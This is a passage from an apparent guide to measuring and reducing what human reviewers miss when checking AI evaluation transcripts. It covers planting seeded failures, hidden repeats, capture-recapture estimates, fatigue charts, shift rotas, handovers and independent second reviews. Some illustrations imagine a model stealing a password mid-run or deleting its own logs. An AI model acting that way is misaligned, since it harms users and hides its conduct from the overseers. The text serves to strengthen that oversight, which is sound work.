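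Rereading a few passed transcripts at random rarely helps. A colleague who never makes mistakes and rereads 200 of the 9,458 has a 73% chance of finding none of the 15 misses. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the colleague would have to reread about 1,700.

Teams can learn more about what evaluators miss, with less reading, by planting known failures, showing evaluators some of their earlier items again, or comparing the failures that two evaluators find in the same transcripts. They can use each method during the evaluation, while there is still time to send someone home or redo their work.

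### Planting known failures

A seeded failure is a known failure that someone secretly places among real items, so that the share caught estimates the hit rate. The idea is older than airport screening. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales quote the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who noted in 1964 that people had often suggested something similar for radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Software engineers have planted fake defects in programs since 1972, according to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001).

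Airports have the most experience with measuring misses during real work. Software called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the images of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags and records whether the officer presses the alarm button. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyzes almost 1.2 million of these tests at one European airport. When an officer catches a fake threat, a message tells them so, and they must then inspect the same bag again without the fake image. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes a similar message for fakes that an officer misses.

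An evaluation team can copy most of this, but it should build the seeds before it gets access to the model. Real failures from earlier models make good seeds. If there aren't enough, someone can write a failure into a normal transcript. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes doing this with records of AI agents and reports an error in its own answer key. One planted change broke two rules, so the key counted a correct finding as a false alarm. To avoid this, someone who didn't build the seed should read the whole transcript and list every failure in it.

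Realistic seeds are hard to make. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 officers to rate 600 bags with projected threats, and 34% of the images looked wrong in some way. A weapon might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where no terrorist would hide it. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but 8% of those with a bag or suitcase.

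The equivalent in a transcript is a model that steals a password at line 340 and carries on at line 341 as if nothing had happened. A seed is more convincing if the builder plants the action and then lets a model generate the rest of the run. The team can also mix its seeds with old real failures and check whether colleagues catch both equally often. *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation of X-ray Threat Image Projection* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000) describes a similar comparison that US aviation officials planned for airport images.

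Suppose five reviewers read 2,000 transcripts each over a week, and a coordinator adds 40 seeds to each person's queue. The seeds add 2% to the queue, or 48 minutes of work per reviewer at 72 seconds per transcript. The coordinator, who doesn't review, gives the seeds ordinary file names and keeps the only list of them. Reviewers should know that seeds exist, as airport officers do, but not how many there are or where. Each reviewer gets eight seeds a day at random times, with the same mix of easy and hard ones every day. Otherwise, reviewers could score lower on Friday just because that day's seeds were harder.

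Before anyone counts failures, the coordinator removes all 200 seeds and checks that the number removed matches the number added. If the team caught 75% of the seeds and forgot this step, it would add 150 fake failures to its count of 45 real ones. The coordinator also needs to be reachable during the week, so that a flagged seed doesn't set off an emergency at the company.

Seeds are safest when built from spare runs that don't count toward the results. A seed in a real transcript could make an evaluator miss a real failure because, as Donnelly and colleagues note, people who have found one target often miss a second. Someone would then also have to read the version without the seed.

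### What 30 out of 40 can show

If a reviewer catches 30 of 40 seeds, the measured hit rate is 75%. The true hit rates that could plausibly have produced this result run from about 60% to 86% (the 95% Wilson interval). A reviewer with a true hit rate of 90% would catch 30 or fewer only about once in 200 tries, so this reviewer has very probably fallen below the rested level. But 40 seeds are too few to tell a hit rate of 65% from one of 80%. If all five reviewers together catch 150 of 200, the interval narrows to between 69% and 80%.

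Forty seeds per reviewer are too few to rank people. Buser and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in officers' scores reflected real differences between them rather than luck. With about 100 seeds per officer, the share was 70%, which they consider enough for comparing groups. For decisions about individuals, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 80%, which took 214 seeds on average. By their formula, 40 seeds would give a share of about 48% if reviewers differ as much as the officers did. A team with 40 seeds per reviewer should therefore use them to compare days and conditions, not to decide pay or contracts.

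Seeds also tend to be easier to catch than real failures. At the airport, the hit rate on projected threats rose to around 90% over four years. In covert tests, where people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint, officers caught 79%. Officers who did better on the projected threats also did better in the covert tests, so the scores were still useful for comparing officers. A seeded hit rate of 90% probably overestimates the share of real failures the team catches.

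The airport's scores may have risen because officers got better at the job or because they had seen the same fakes before. Buser and colleagues couldn't separate the two. They recommend replacing the easiest fakes when the average hit rate approaches 90%. In a short evaluation, each reviewer can see each seed just once, but reviewers may still tell each other about them. If the team reuses seeds in its next evaluation, it should add some new ones and compare the hit rates. A higher rate on the old seeds would suggest that reviewers recognize them.

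Seeding also changes the task being measured. In the example, 200 seeds raise the prevalence from 0.6% to about 2.5%, which should weaken the prevalence effect. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), people searched for two rare letters among similar shapes. When the researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained one of the letters, the hit rate on the ordinary displays rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms.

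That side effect is welcome but limited. When the extra displays in another of their experiments always contained the same letter, people got no better at finding the other one. A team that seeds only stolen passwords may therefore get better only at finding stolen passwords. Its measured hit rate also applies only while seeds are in the queue. If the team stops seeding for the last two days to save time, its hit rate may fall without anyone measuring the drop.

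A team may not want to copy the airport system's immediate feedback. Officers who learn that a suspicious bag contained no fake may wrongly assume that it is safe, and a reviewer who flags a real failure and learns that it isn't a seed could make the same mistake. Telling people their results at the end of the day avoids this and probably sacrifices little of the improvement, since Becker and colleagues attribute it to targets seeming more common and not to feedback alone.

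### Showing people the same item twice

A hidden repeat is an item that a person has already judged and sees again without knowing it. Repeats can reveal drifting standards, such as the Bing raters' growing leniency, even when nobody knows the right answers. The coordinator picks items that the person judged while rested, avoids memorable ones, and puts them back in the queue later under new names. The coordinator uses the second answers to measure consistency and leaves them out of the results.

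In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) used hidden repeats in a study of writing style. Two experienced researchers read 1,000 sentences containing the phrase "rather than" and marked which uses annoyed them. Each researcher later saw 80 of the sentences again. One gave the same label to 61 (76%) and the other to 67 (84%). The 95% intervals are about 66% to 84% and 74% to 90%, so the difference between the two researchers could easily be due to chance.

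Overall agreement can hide disagreement about the rare category, which in safety work is usually the important one. The two researchers gave the same label to about 74% of the sentences. But one found 91 uses annoying and the other 66, and they agreed on only 19 of them. Similarly, a reviewer who passed every transcript would agree perfectly with their own earlier answers.

A random set of 40 repeats would include only about two transcripts that the rested reviewer had flagged. The coordinator should therefore include more of them, perhaps using 20 flagged and 20 passed transcripts. Some flagged transcripts will be borderline cases that the reviewer passes the second time even when rested. To account for these, the coordinator can show one set of flagged transcripts on a rested morning and another late in a long day. If the reviewer passes 2 of 20 in the morning and 9 of 20 late in the day,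 a difference that large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time.

Repeats within one batch can also miss slower changes in an evaluator's judgment. Most of the repeated sentences kept their labels, yet one researcher found 11.5% of the 2026 uses annoying in the main study and 17.9% in a later set. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that the researcher had become more sensitive to the phrase, though the later sentences came from a different sample. An evaluation that lasts several weeks should repeat some items from the first week in the last week.

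Even perfect consistency doesn't show that a reviewer is accurate. A reviewer who doesn't recognize a certain kind of attack will pass it both times, and the matching verdicts will count as a success.

### Comparing what two reviewers find

Two reviewers who read the same transcripts can estimate how many failures both of them missed. Biologists developed the method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations by marking and releasing the animals they catch, then counting how many marked ones turn up in the next catch.

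Suppose Ana and Ben each find 45 failures in the 10,000 transcripts, and 34 of those failures were found by both. Ana caught 34 of Ben's 45, which suggests she catches about 76% of failures. If her 45 are 76% of all the failures, the total is 45 × 45 / 34, or about 60. Together they found 56 different failures, so there are probably about four that neither of them found.

For this to work, Ana and Ben must not discuss the transcripts, and each must record their answers before seeing the other's. A colleague then removes their false alarms, which would otherwise distort the estimate, and identifies the failures both found.

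El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated 48,000 software inspections and found that a slightly different formula, Chapman's, works best for two people. It adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end, which here gives 46 × 46 / 35 − 1, also about 60. Unlike the simple version, it still gives an answer if the two people find no failures in common. Public health researchers use it too. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020*, for instance, uses it to estimate missed infections.

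The estimate should come with an interval, as Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002) argue in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*. For Ana and Ben, the interval runs from about 56, the number they found, to 64.

Both formulas assume that a reviewer is equally likely to find a failure whether or not the other reviewer found it. This can be wrong even if they never speak, because some failures are harder to spot than others. Suppose 40 of the 60 failures are easy, and each reviewer has a 95% chance of finding each one. The other 20 are hard, and the chance is 35%.

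| Kind of failure | Number | Each reviewer finds | Both find |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 40 | 38 | 36 |
| Hard | 20 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| All | 60 | 45 | about 39 |

Each reviewer still finds 45 failures, but the overlap rises to 39, and the estimate falls to 45 × 45 / 39, or about 52. By this estimate, they missed only one failure between them, when they actually missed nine. The interval also shrinks, to between about 51 and 54, so the wrong estimate looks more precise than the right one did. With an overlap of 41, the estimate would be 49, below the team's limit of 50.

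Underestimates are common. When Briand and colleagues applied several versions of the method to software documents with known defects, the estimates tended to be too low, especially with fewer than four inspectors. Evaluators who talk to each other also overlap more in what they find, which lowers the estimate, while dividing up the work by type of failure reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too high. Making separate estimates for easy and hard failures can help, but in the example the estimate for hard failures would depend on just two or three shared failures. It would be about 25 with two and about 16 with three.

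A team can't easily prove that its reviewers have different blind spots. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes a test of whether doctors and AI models fail on the same cases. In its example, a doctor and a model with independent errors would pass the test in 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Without evidence on that scale, a team should treat 52 as a probable minimum.

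The overlap also helps check the seeds. If Ana catches 90% of the seeds but only 76% of the real failures that Ben found, the seeds are probably too easy. The true gap may be even larger, because any blind spots she shares with Ben inflate the 76%.

Having two reviewers read every transcript takes twice as many hours, but having both read only some of them gives a much less stable estimate. A fifth of the transcripts would contain about 12 failures. If each reviewer found nine, the estimate for the full set would be about 58 failures if seven were found by both reviewers, and about 68 if six were.

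### Charting the results

A chart needs a baseline. The five reviewers could practice on old transcripts the week before the model arrives, when they are rested. Suppose they catch 180 of 200 seeds, or 90%. During the evaluation, they see 40 seeds a day between them, with these invented results:

| Day | Seeds caught (of 40) | Hit rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | 37 | 93% | 80% to 97% |
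| Tuesday | 35 | 88% | 74% to 95% |
| Wednesday | 36 | 90% | 77% to 96% |
| Thursday | 33 | 83% | 68% to 91% |
| Friday | 30 | 75% | 60% to 86% |

The team needs to decide beforehand which score will trigger an alarm. If it chooses 31 or fewer, it will get a false alarm on about 1.5% of days while its hit rate is still 90%, and an alarm on about 70% of days if its hit rate has fallen to 75%. Friday's score of 30 is therefore more than noise, while Tuesday's dip isn't worth worrying about.

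A single hour has too few seeds to judge a team's hit rate. With five seeds an hour, a team with a 75% hit rate would catch all five in about a quarter of the hours. Adding up the same hour across the week gives 25 seeds, enough to show a large drop toward the end of the day. Airports can detect smaller changes because they have far more data. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a security research center, describes a study in which officers with a high workload caught 2% fewer projected threats after ten minutes, and their detection rate then declined faster. To detect a fall from 90% to 88% reliably, a team would need nearly 4,000 seeds in each period it compared.

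The chart is more informative if the coordinator also plants transcripts known to be harmless and plots how many of them people flag. These false alarms help show whether people have become stricter or, like the strained reviewer, worse at telling failures from harmless transcripts. Plotting the repeats as well can show whether people have started passing transcripts they flagged earlier in the week.

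After an alarm, the team should set aside everything it has reviewed since the last good reading, which here means at least Friday's 2,000 transcripts. Rested people can then reread them, starting with the tests for the most dangerous behavior. Rereading all 2,000 takes 40 hours at 72 seconds each, so the team may have to extend the deadline or leave those transcripts out of its claim. A statistical correction could adjust the count of failures, but it couldn't identify which transcripts contain them.

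Thursday is harder to judge. A score of 33 didn't set off the alarm, but a team at 90% would score 33 or lower only about 10% of the time, and the alarm misses almost a third of days when a team is at 75%. If the final count is close to the limit, it would be safer to treat Wednesday as the last good reading and reread 4,000 transcripts.

Checking twice a day would halve the work at risk after each alarm, but each check would have only 20 seeds and, with a similar false alarm rate, would detect a fall to 75% only about 38% of the time. A team that wants faster warnings without losing reliability has to build more seeds.

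## Scheduling breaks, shifts and handovers

A team will have fewer transcripts to reread if its schedule keeps evaluators from getting too tired. The schedule has to set how long they read before a break, how long the break lasts, how long they work in a day, and who takes over when they stop.

### How long to read before a break

Under European Union rules, airport security officers should not normally review X-ray images for more than 20 minutes at a stretch, according to CASRA. They must then spend at least ten minutes resting or doing another job at the checkpoint. In *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, Buser (2023) suspects that the limit comes from laboratory research on vigilance, like Mackworth's, and not from studies of baggage screening. She bases this on a conversation with an airport security expert.

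*Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) tested the rule with 71 professional officers. Each officer searched simulated bags in two one-hour sessions, one with threats in half the bags and the other with threats in an eighth of them. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, and the other worked straight through. Detection didn't decline in either group, and breaks didn't affect it. When threats were rarer, officers flagged fewer harmless bags after the first 20 minutes, much as the mammography experts did. Officers who worked without breaks reported more distress, which could matter to people who do the same task every day for two weeks.

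In the airport trial described earlier, officers who could stop when they liked caught about the same share of fake threats as colleagues who kept to the 20-minute rule. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports that these 22 officers worked for 35 minutes at a time on average. They said afterward that screening became difficult after about 39 minutes and that about 32 minutes was ideal. Buser and colleagues suggest allowing screening sessions of 30 to 40 minutes.

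The trial is weaker evidence for self-chosen breaks than it seems, because the officers recorded ending only 129 of their 1,170 sessions for reasons of their own. Evaluators may also choose their breaks badly, since people with a deadline tend to skip breaks and people who have slept too little for weeks are poor judges of how impaired they are. But a single time limit for everyone doesn't account for how much people vary. In the trial, differences between officers explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in hit rates as time on task, workload, time of day and date combined.

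A team could therefore set a maximum session length and let people stop sooner. For transcripts that people read at their own pace, 45 minutes is a cautious compromise between the airport figures and the two-hour sessions of the mammography experts. Anyone who watches an agent live, or labels from a queue that moves at a fixed speed, should probably stop after 20 minutes. Buser and colleagues cite records from another airport, where the hit rate of officers who had to judge more than 5.4 images a minute fell from 94% at the start to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30.

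### How long a break helps

Breaks help, but not for long. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Modulating break types induces divergent low band EEG processes during post-break improvement*, gave 19 young adults a half-hour vigilance test three times: once without a break, once with 15 minutes of sitting still halfway through, and once with 15 minutes on an exercise bike instead. Both kinds of break immediately shortened reaction times by similar amounts. But by the last three minutes of the test, which ended 15 minutes after the break, people were 8% slower than at the start if they had rested and 7% slower if they had cycled, compared with 12% slower without a break. The analysis excluded responses that took longer than half a second, so it can't show whether breaks prevent the lapses that make people miss things.

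*Rostering in Air Traffic Control* (Terenzi, Ricciardi and Di Nocera, 2022), a review of shift research, cites two studies in which attention improved for about the first half hour after a break. It recommends roughly half an hour of break for every two hours of work during the day, and more at night. Breaks seem to improve people's mood more if they rest or talk to others than if they do other work, such as email. Naps can help on night shifts. Controllers who had 40 minutes to nap slept for about 20 and then performed better, though the improvement didn't last the rest of the shift. After a nap, people also need 20 to 30 minutes to wake up properly before they do anything demanding.

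If a break helps for only half an hour, a long lunch can't make up for skipping other breaks. It also makes sense to give evaluators the most dangerous category of transcripts just after a break.

A two-hour block could have 45 minutes of reading, a ten-minute break, another 45 minutes of reading and a 20-minute break. Three such blocks, an hour for lunch and an hour for notes and borderline cases make an eight-hour day with four and a half hours of reading. At 72 seconds per transcript, a reviewer would read 225 a day. The five reviewers who shared 10,000 transcripts in the earlier example would have had to read for eight hours a day without a break.

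### Shorter shifts and heavier workloads

Hospitals have tested shorter shifts carefully. *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors* (Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues, 2004) compared two schedules for interns (doctors in their first year of training) in two intensive care units of a Boston hospital. On the traditional schedule, three interns took turns working shifts of 24 hours or more. On the new one, four interns shared the work in shifts of at most about 16 hours and slept nearly an hour more per day. Observers followed the interns day and night to record errors, and two doctors who didn't know which schedule applied judged each incident.

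The interns made 136 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the long shifts and 100 on the shorter ones. Serious diagnostic errors, which most resemble a reviewer's misses, fell from 18.6 to 3.3 per 1,000 patient-days, but there were only 24 of them on the long shifts and 3 on the shorter ones. The trial was too small to show whether fewer patients came to harm.

A later trial, known as ROSTERS, had the opposite result. *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020) studied six children's intensive care units that replaced shifts of 24 hours or more with shifts of 16 hours or less. The doctors slept almost four hours more per week and did better on alertness tests, yet their serious errors rose from 79 to 97 per 1,000 patient-days.

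Workload is the most likely explanation. The Boston hospital added a fourth intern to keep the number of patients per intern steady, but in ROSTERS the average number of patients per doctor rose from 6.7 to 8.8. Errors increased at the three hospitals where doctors had the most patients to begin with, and fell at the one where they had the fewest. Extra handovers explain the result less well, because handovers increased at all six hospitals but errors rose at only three.

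But the size of the workload effect is very uncertain. When the researchers adjusted for patients per doctor, their estimates ranged from 46% fewer errors on the shorter shifts to 32% more, depending on how they entered workload into the model. Neither trial was designed to vary workload, and the two involved different doctors and patients. Still, they give teams good reason to check the load per person before calling shorter hours an improvement. Reviewers who go home earlier but keep the same queue and deadline lose less sleep but have to work faster.

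Most evaluators are choosing between eight-hour and 12-hour shifts. Terenzi and colleagues cite a review that estimated twice the risk of incidents on 12-hour shifts as on eight-hour ones, and a study of 52 air traffic controllers that found no difference between eight-hour and ten-hour day shifts. *Safe limits on work hours for the nursing profession* reports that overtime doubled nurses' odds of making at least one error. Risk also grows over a run of shifts. In pooled data from several industries, incidents were about 17% more likely on the fourth day in a row than on the first, and 36% more likely on the fourth night. These figures favor days of eight to ten hours, with time off after four or five days in a row, although incidents at work are not the same as failures that evaluators miss.

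The gap between shifts needs planning too, because people don't sleep through all of it. Train drivers with 12 hours off slept 5.2 hours on average, according to a study that Terenzi and colleagues describe. They slept 7.9 hours if the gap began between 8 and 10 p.m., but only 3.1 if it began between 8 and 10 a.m. A 12-hour gap is therefore reasonable for an evaluator who stops at nine in the evening, but too short for one who stops at nine in the morning to recover from working all night.

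### Handing over a half-finished evaluation

Shorter shifts mean more handovers, and each handover can lose information. In the 2004 trial, the interns' shifts overlapped by an hour in the evening so that the intern leaving could brief the one arriving. The researchers also designed a form for this, but the interns never fully adopted it. In some teams the briefings were poor, and the night intern often didn't know the history of patients who had arrived that day. Errors still fell, but Landrigan and colleagues recommend adding a formal evening meeting for the whole team.

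Many hospitals now use a format called I-PASS, which divides a handover into five parts. An evaluation team can adapt it, as in this invented note from Ana to Chloe.

| Part | In a hospital | In an evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severity | How ill the patient is | Urgent: 48 confirmed failures, and the limit is 50 |
| Summary | History and treatment so far | We have read 6,200 of 10,000 transcripts. A tool crashed in 40 of the cyber runs |
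| Actions | What to do, who does it and by when | Chloe repeats the 40 runs by noon. Dev asks the company about the login in transcript 5,117 |
| What could change | What might happen, and the response | If the runs crash again, leave that test out of the claim and tell the coordinator |
| Repeating back | The arriving doctor restates the plan | Chloe restates the plan and asks questions before Ana leaves |

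Tired people easily skip the last part, but it is the only one that shows whether the other person has understood. Ana should leave out her opinion of any transcript that someone else still has to judge, because they may accept "probably harmless" before they have read it. A half-hour overlap between two people every day for eight days takes eight hours of work in total, enough to read 400 transcripts.

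### Who is fit to work today

People may not sleep enough even when their schedule gives them time to, so nuclear power plants in the United States limit work hours and also let workers say that they are unfit. Federal regulations in the eCFR require plants to schedule shifts with the aim of preventing impairment from fatigue. *LS-AA-119-1003 — Calculating Work Hours*, a set of study notes on one plant procedure, lists limits of 16 hours of work in any 24 hours, 26 in any 48 hours and 72 in any seven days. Workers must also have ten hours off between shifts and a 34-hour break in every nine days. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, gives the same 72-hour and 34-hour figures.

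According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Protecting Against Fatigued Nuclear Plant Workers*, a worker who has been up with a sick child can declare themselves fatigued without fear of reprisal. An evaluation team could adopt the same policy at almost no cost, as long as contractors don't lose pay for using it.

The nuclear rules may soon become more flexible, because the NRC proposed changes to its fitness-for-duty regulations in 2026. Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported in March that the agency expected to have its overhauled rules ready by November 23. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the proposal would let plants use alternative fatigue controls for up to 60 days if outside events forced staff to stay on site. A model release is hardly an emergency of that kind, because the company chooses the date.

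The 90-hour weeks that some AI company employees described would exceed the nuclear limit by 18 hours. But because the limit only counts hours of work, a person can stay within it and still be short of sleep. In 2005, Drew Dawson and Kirsty McCulloch proposed judging fitness for work by recent sleep instead. By their method, people are at higher risk if they have slept less than five hours in the past 24 or less than 12 in the past 48. The risk is also higher if, by the end of the shift, they will have been awake for longer than they slept in those 48 hours.

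Someone who slept six hours on each of the last two nights and woke at seven in the morning would therefore have to stop at seven in the evening. But they could pass this test every day for two weeks, and people who slept that little in the two-week laboratory experiment ended up badly impaired. A team can use the two-day test for ordinary reading, but the red-team log's stricter definition of a rested person is safer for the sign-off because it also covers the past two weeks.

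Software could in principle make such decisions for every item. Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, built a system that chooses a labeler for each item based on their past accuracy, mood and fatigue, and reports that it reduced labeling errors. But Mortágua simulated the labelers and set fatigue to worsen their performance by 2% or 4%, which gave a system with fatigue data a built-in advantage. The experiment can't show that real labelers get worse by that much, or that a team could measure their mood and fatigue well enough to act on it. A coordinator can try the basic idea without software by giving the hardest items to people who slept well.

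### A rota for six reviewers over ten days

This sample rota starts on a Monday. Everyone works from nine to five in the two-hour blocks described above, and nobody works at night.

| Day | Ana and Ben | Chloe and Dev | Elif and Femi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, Monday | Read | Read | Read |
| 2, Tuesday | Read | Read | Read |
| 3, Wednesday | Off | Read | Read |
| 4, Thursday | Off | Read | Read |
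| 5, Friday | Read | Off | Read |
| 6, Saturday | Read | Off | Off |
| 7, Sunday | Read | Read | Off |
| 8, Monday | Read | Read | Off |
| 9, Tuesday | Write the report | Reread after alarms, close open cases | Study the evidence |
| 10, Wednesday | Off | Answer questions | Sign off in the morning |

Nobody works more than five days in a row, and everyone gets at least two consecutive days off. Elif and Femi read enough in the first week to know the material, then take three days off before returning to it. They study the evidence on Tuesday but don't decide until they have slept. If one of them sleeps badly that night, Chloe can take their place, provided she meets the definition of rested. If she doesn't, the sign-off waits until Thursday.

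The rota contains 34 person-days of reading, or 153 hours. At 72 seconds per transcript, the team will read 7,650 of the 10,000 transcripts. To read them all in the same time, reviewers would have to cut this to 55 seconds, which would raise the load per person by 31%. The number of patients per doctor in ROSTERS rose by the same proportion. Two more readers working six days each would cover the remaining transcripts at the original pace.

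### When rotation does harm

When a rested reviewer takes over from someone who has read 200 runs of the same test, the new reviewer doesn't know which odd-looking commands are normal for it. Landrigan and colleagues dropped a plan to bring in separate doctors for the nights, partly because such doctors often know the patients less well. Reviewers can keep more of their context if they stay with one family of tests and finish a long transcript before taking a break, even if they run a few minutes past the limit.

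Rotation can also make a model appear to change when only the reviewer has changed. Suppose one reviewer wrongly flags 5% of harmless transcripts and another flags 2%. When the second takes over a test on Thursday, the number of flags roughly halves. Giving every reviewer a random share of every test avoids this, but then nobody gets to know any test well. Random assignment works best where failures are easy to define, such as a reply that contains a working password. For long agent runs, it is probably better to keep reviewers on the same tests and have all six read a common batch on the first day and again midway to compare what they flag.

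Some teams have nobody to rotate in. For example, a team may have only one chemist who can judge whether a chemistry answer is dangerous. If that chemist catches 75% of the failures when tired and a rested generalist catches half, the tired chemist is still more useful. The team can take all other work away from the chemist and save the chemistry transcripts for the morning. If the chemist still doesn't have enough rested hours to review them all, the team needs to find a second chemist or make weaker claims about the chemistry results.

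## Adding independent re-checks by other people

Under the sample rota, only one person reads each transcript unless an alarm sends it back. If that person misses a failure, nobody is likely to find it before the sign-off. In an independent re-check, a second person judges the transcript without seeing the first judgment, which gives the team another chance to catch the failure. The re-check helps less if the two people tend to miss the same failures.

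### What a second reviewer adds

The strained reviewer in the earlier example misses 25% of failures, or 15 of 60. Suppose an equally strained colleague reads the same 10,000 transcripts, and the team flags any transcript that either of them flags. The team then misses a failure only if both reviewers miss it. If their errors are unrelated, that happens for 6.25% of failures (25% of 25%), or about 4 of the 60. But each reviewer also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless transcripts, and they mostly flag different ones, so false alarms rise from 497 to 969.

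Two people's errors are rarely unrelated. Statisticians measure the link with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if one person's misses are no guide to the other's and 1 if both always miss the same failures. If each reviewer misses a share *q* of the failures, the share that both miss is

*q*² + ρ*q*(1 − *q*).

The first term is the share of failures that both reviewers would miss by coincidence. The second is the share added by correlated errors, which the two reviewers tend to make on the same items. With *q* = 0.25 and ρ = 0.5, the formula gives 0.0625 + 0.09375, or about 16%, so the pair misses about 9 of the 60 failures. If the first reviewer misses a failure, the second has a 62.5% chance of missing it too, instead of 25%.

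The team's limit is 50 failures. If the pair's errors are unrelated, they find about 56 failures and the model almost certainly fails, as it should. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they find about 51, and the model is about as likely to pass as to fail.

The team could instead flag a transcript only if both reviewers flag it, or have a rested third person settle the disagreements. In the table, the third person is assumed to catch 90% of failures and wrongly flag 5% of harmless transcripts. In the columns for correlated errors, the two reviewers' false alarms also correlate at 0.5.

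| Rule | Misses, unrelated errors | Misses, correlated errors | False alarms, unrelated errors | False alarms, correlated errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One strained reviewer | 15 | 15 | 497 | 497 |
| Flag if either does | 4 | 9 | 969 | 733 |
| Flag only if both do | 26 | 21 | 25 | 261 |
| Third person settles disagreements | 6 | 10 or 11 | 72 | 285 |

Requiring both reviewers to agree before flagging a failure catches fewer failures than using one reviewer, because a lapse by either person causes a miss. It makes sense only where a false alarm does more harm than a miss. The third person removes most of the false alarms but adds one or two misses. If errors are unrelated, that person has to read 967 disputed transcripts, which takes about 19 hours at 72 seconds each. The real results would probably be somewhat worse, since transcripts that two people disagreed on are likely to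 be harder than average.

In theory, one strained reviewer could also get down to 4 misses by flagging more freely. Under the signal detection model used earlier, this would produce about 2,150 false alarms, compared with the pair's 969. A second reading of everything takes 200 hours, so adding a second reader saves time only if clearing a false alarm takes more than about ten minutes. A second reader is most useful for catching failures that the first reviewer never noticed, since flagging more freely can't recover those.

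### Why two people miss the same failures

Ana and Ben, the two reviewers in the earlier capture-recapture example, never discussed the transcripts, but they missed about nine of the same failures because 20 of the 60 were hard to spot. This difference in difficulty alone produced a correlation of about 0.43 between their misses.

If the rubric leaves out a kind of failure, such as a model deleting its own logs, everyone who follows the rubric will tend to let that failure pass, and adding more readers with the same rubric will help little. The team could tell the second reviewer what harm the test is about but withhold the list of usual signs. The two reviewers will then disagree more often, which creates more work for the third person who resolves their disagreements.

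Two reviewers who work the same shift and read transcripts in the same order get tired on the same ones. Suppose a queue contains 60 failures, spread evenly, and each reviewer misses 10% of the failures in the first half they read and 40% in the second. If they read in the same order, they both miss about 5 of the 60. If one of them starts from the end, they both miss only about 2, because each is fresh for the half that the other reads while tired.

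In the English mammography trial, having the second expert read the scans in reverse order made no significant difference to the number of cancers found. But the experts' performance barely declined over a session, so there was little for the reversal to correct. A team whose hit rate on seeded items falls late in the day has more to gain, and changing the order adds no work.

Reversing the order won't help if both people have too little time. Hurried searchers tend to skip unexpected places, so two hurried reviewers may skip the same parts of a transcript. The second reviewer therefore needs enough time for each transcript, even if that means re-checking fewer of them.

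To keep the two judgments separate, the coordinator should give the second reviewer a copy of each transcript without flags, comments or an AI grader's score. Neither reviewer should learn the other's answers until both have submitted their own. The second reviewer should also be rested and report to someone who isn't responsible for meeting the release date. Otherwise, both reviewers have the same reason to decide that a borderline case is fine.

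The third reviewer also needs to be rested, and can start by reading the disputed transcript without knowing who flagged it. If they find nothing, they should look at the line that worried the first or second reviewer. This takes longer than starting with that line, but they may notice something that neither reviewer saw.

### Second checks in practice

Results from breast screening programs broadly fit the arithmetic above. A second reader finds some additional cancers. Recalls rise if either reader can recall a woman, but they can fall if someone settles the readers' disagreements. In England, a third expert or a panel often does this.

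Two experts together still missed about 19% of cancers in the English trial. If their misses were unrelated, each would have to miss about 44% alone. More likely, many of these cancers weren't visible yet, or hadn't formed, when the women had their mammograms. Extra readers can't find those cancers, just as extra evaluators can't find a harmful act that the transcript doesn't record.

Hospitals have found it harder to keep second checks independent. Many require two nurses to check high-risk medicines, but the first nurse may tell the second what answer to expect. Researchers call this a primed check. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, summarizes a study by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double-checks. Only about 1% of the checks were fully independent, and the primed ones brought no significant benefit. Managers who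 looked only at the signatures would have thought the policy was working.

Nurses' reasons for priming checks would be familiar to an evaluation team near a deadline. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, nurses said they had too few people and too little time. Some also considered the second check unnecessary for familiar medicines and patients. One nurse said of an unchanged dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it’s still right today". A reviewer who has seen 200 harmless runs of the same test may also think the next one doesn't need a second check.

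Even a check that covers the right step can fail. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes emergency exercises in which nurses made 29 errors that a double-check could still have caught, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the two nurses checked the incorrect step together and missed the mistake. Urgency may have made these checks worse than usual, but evaluation teams add second checks for hurried situations like these.

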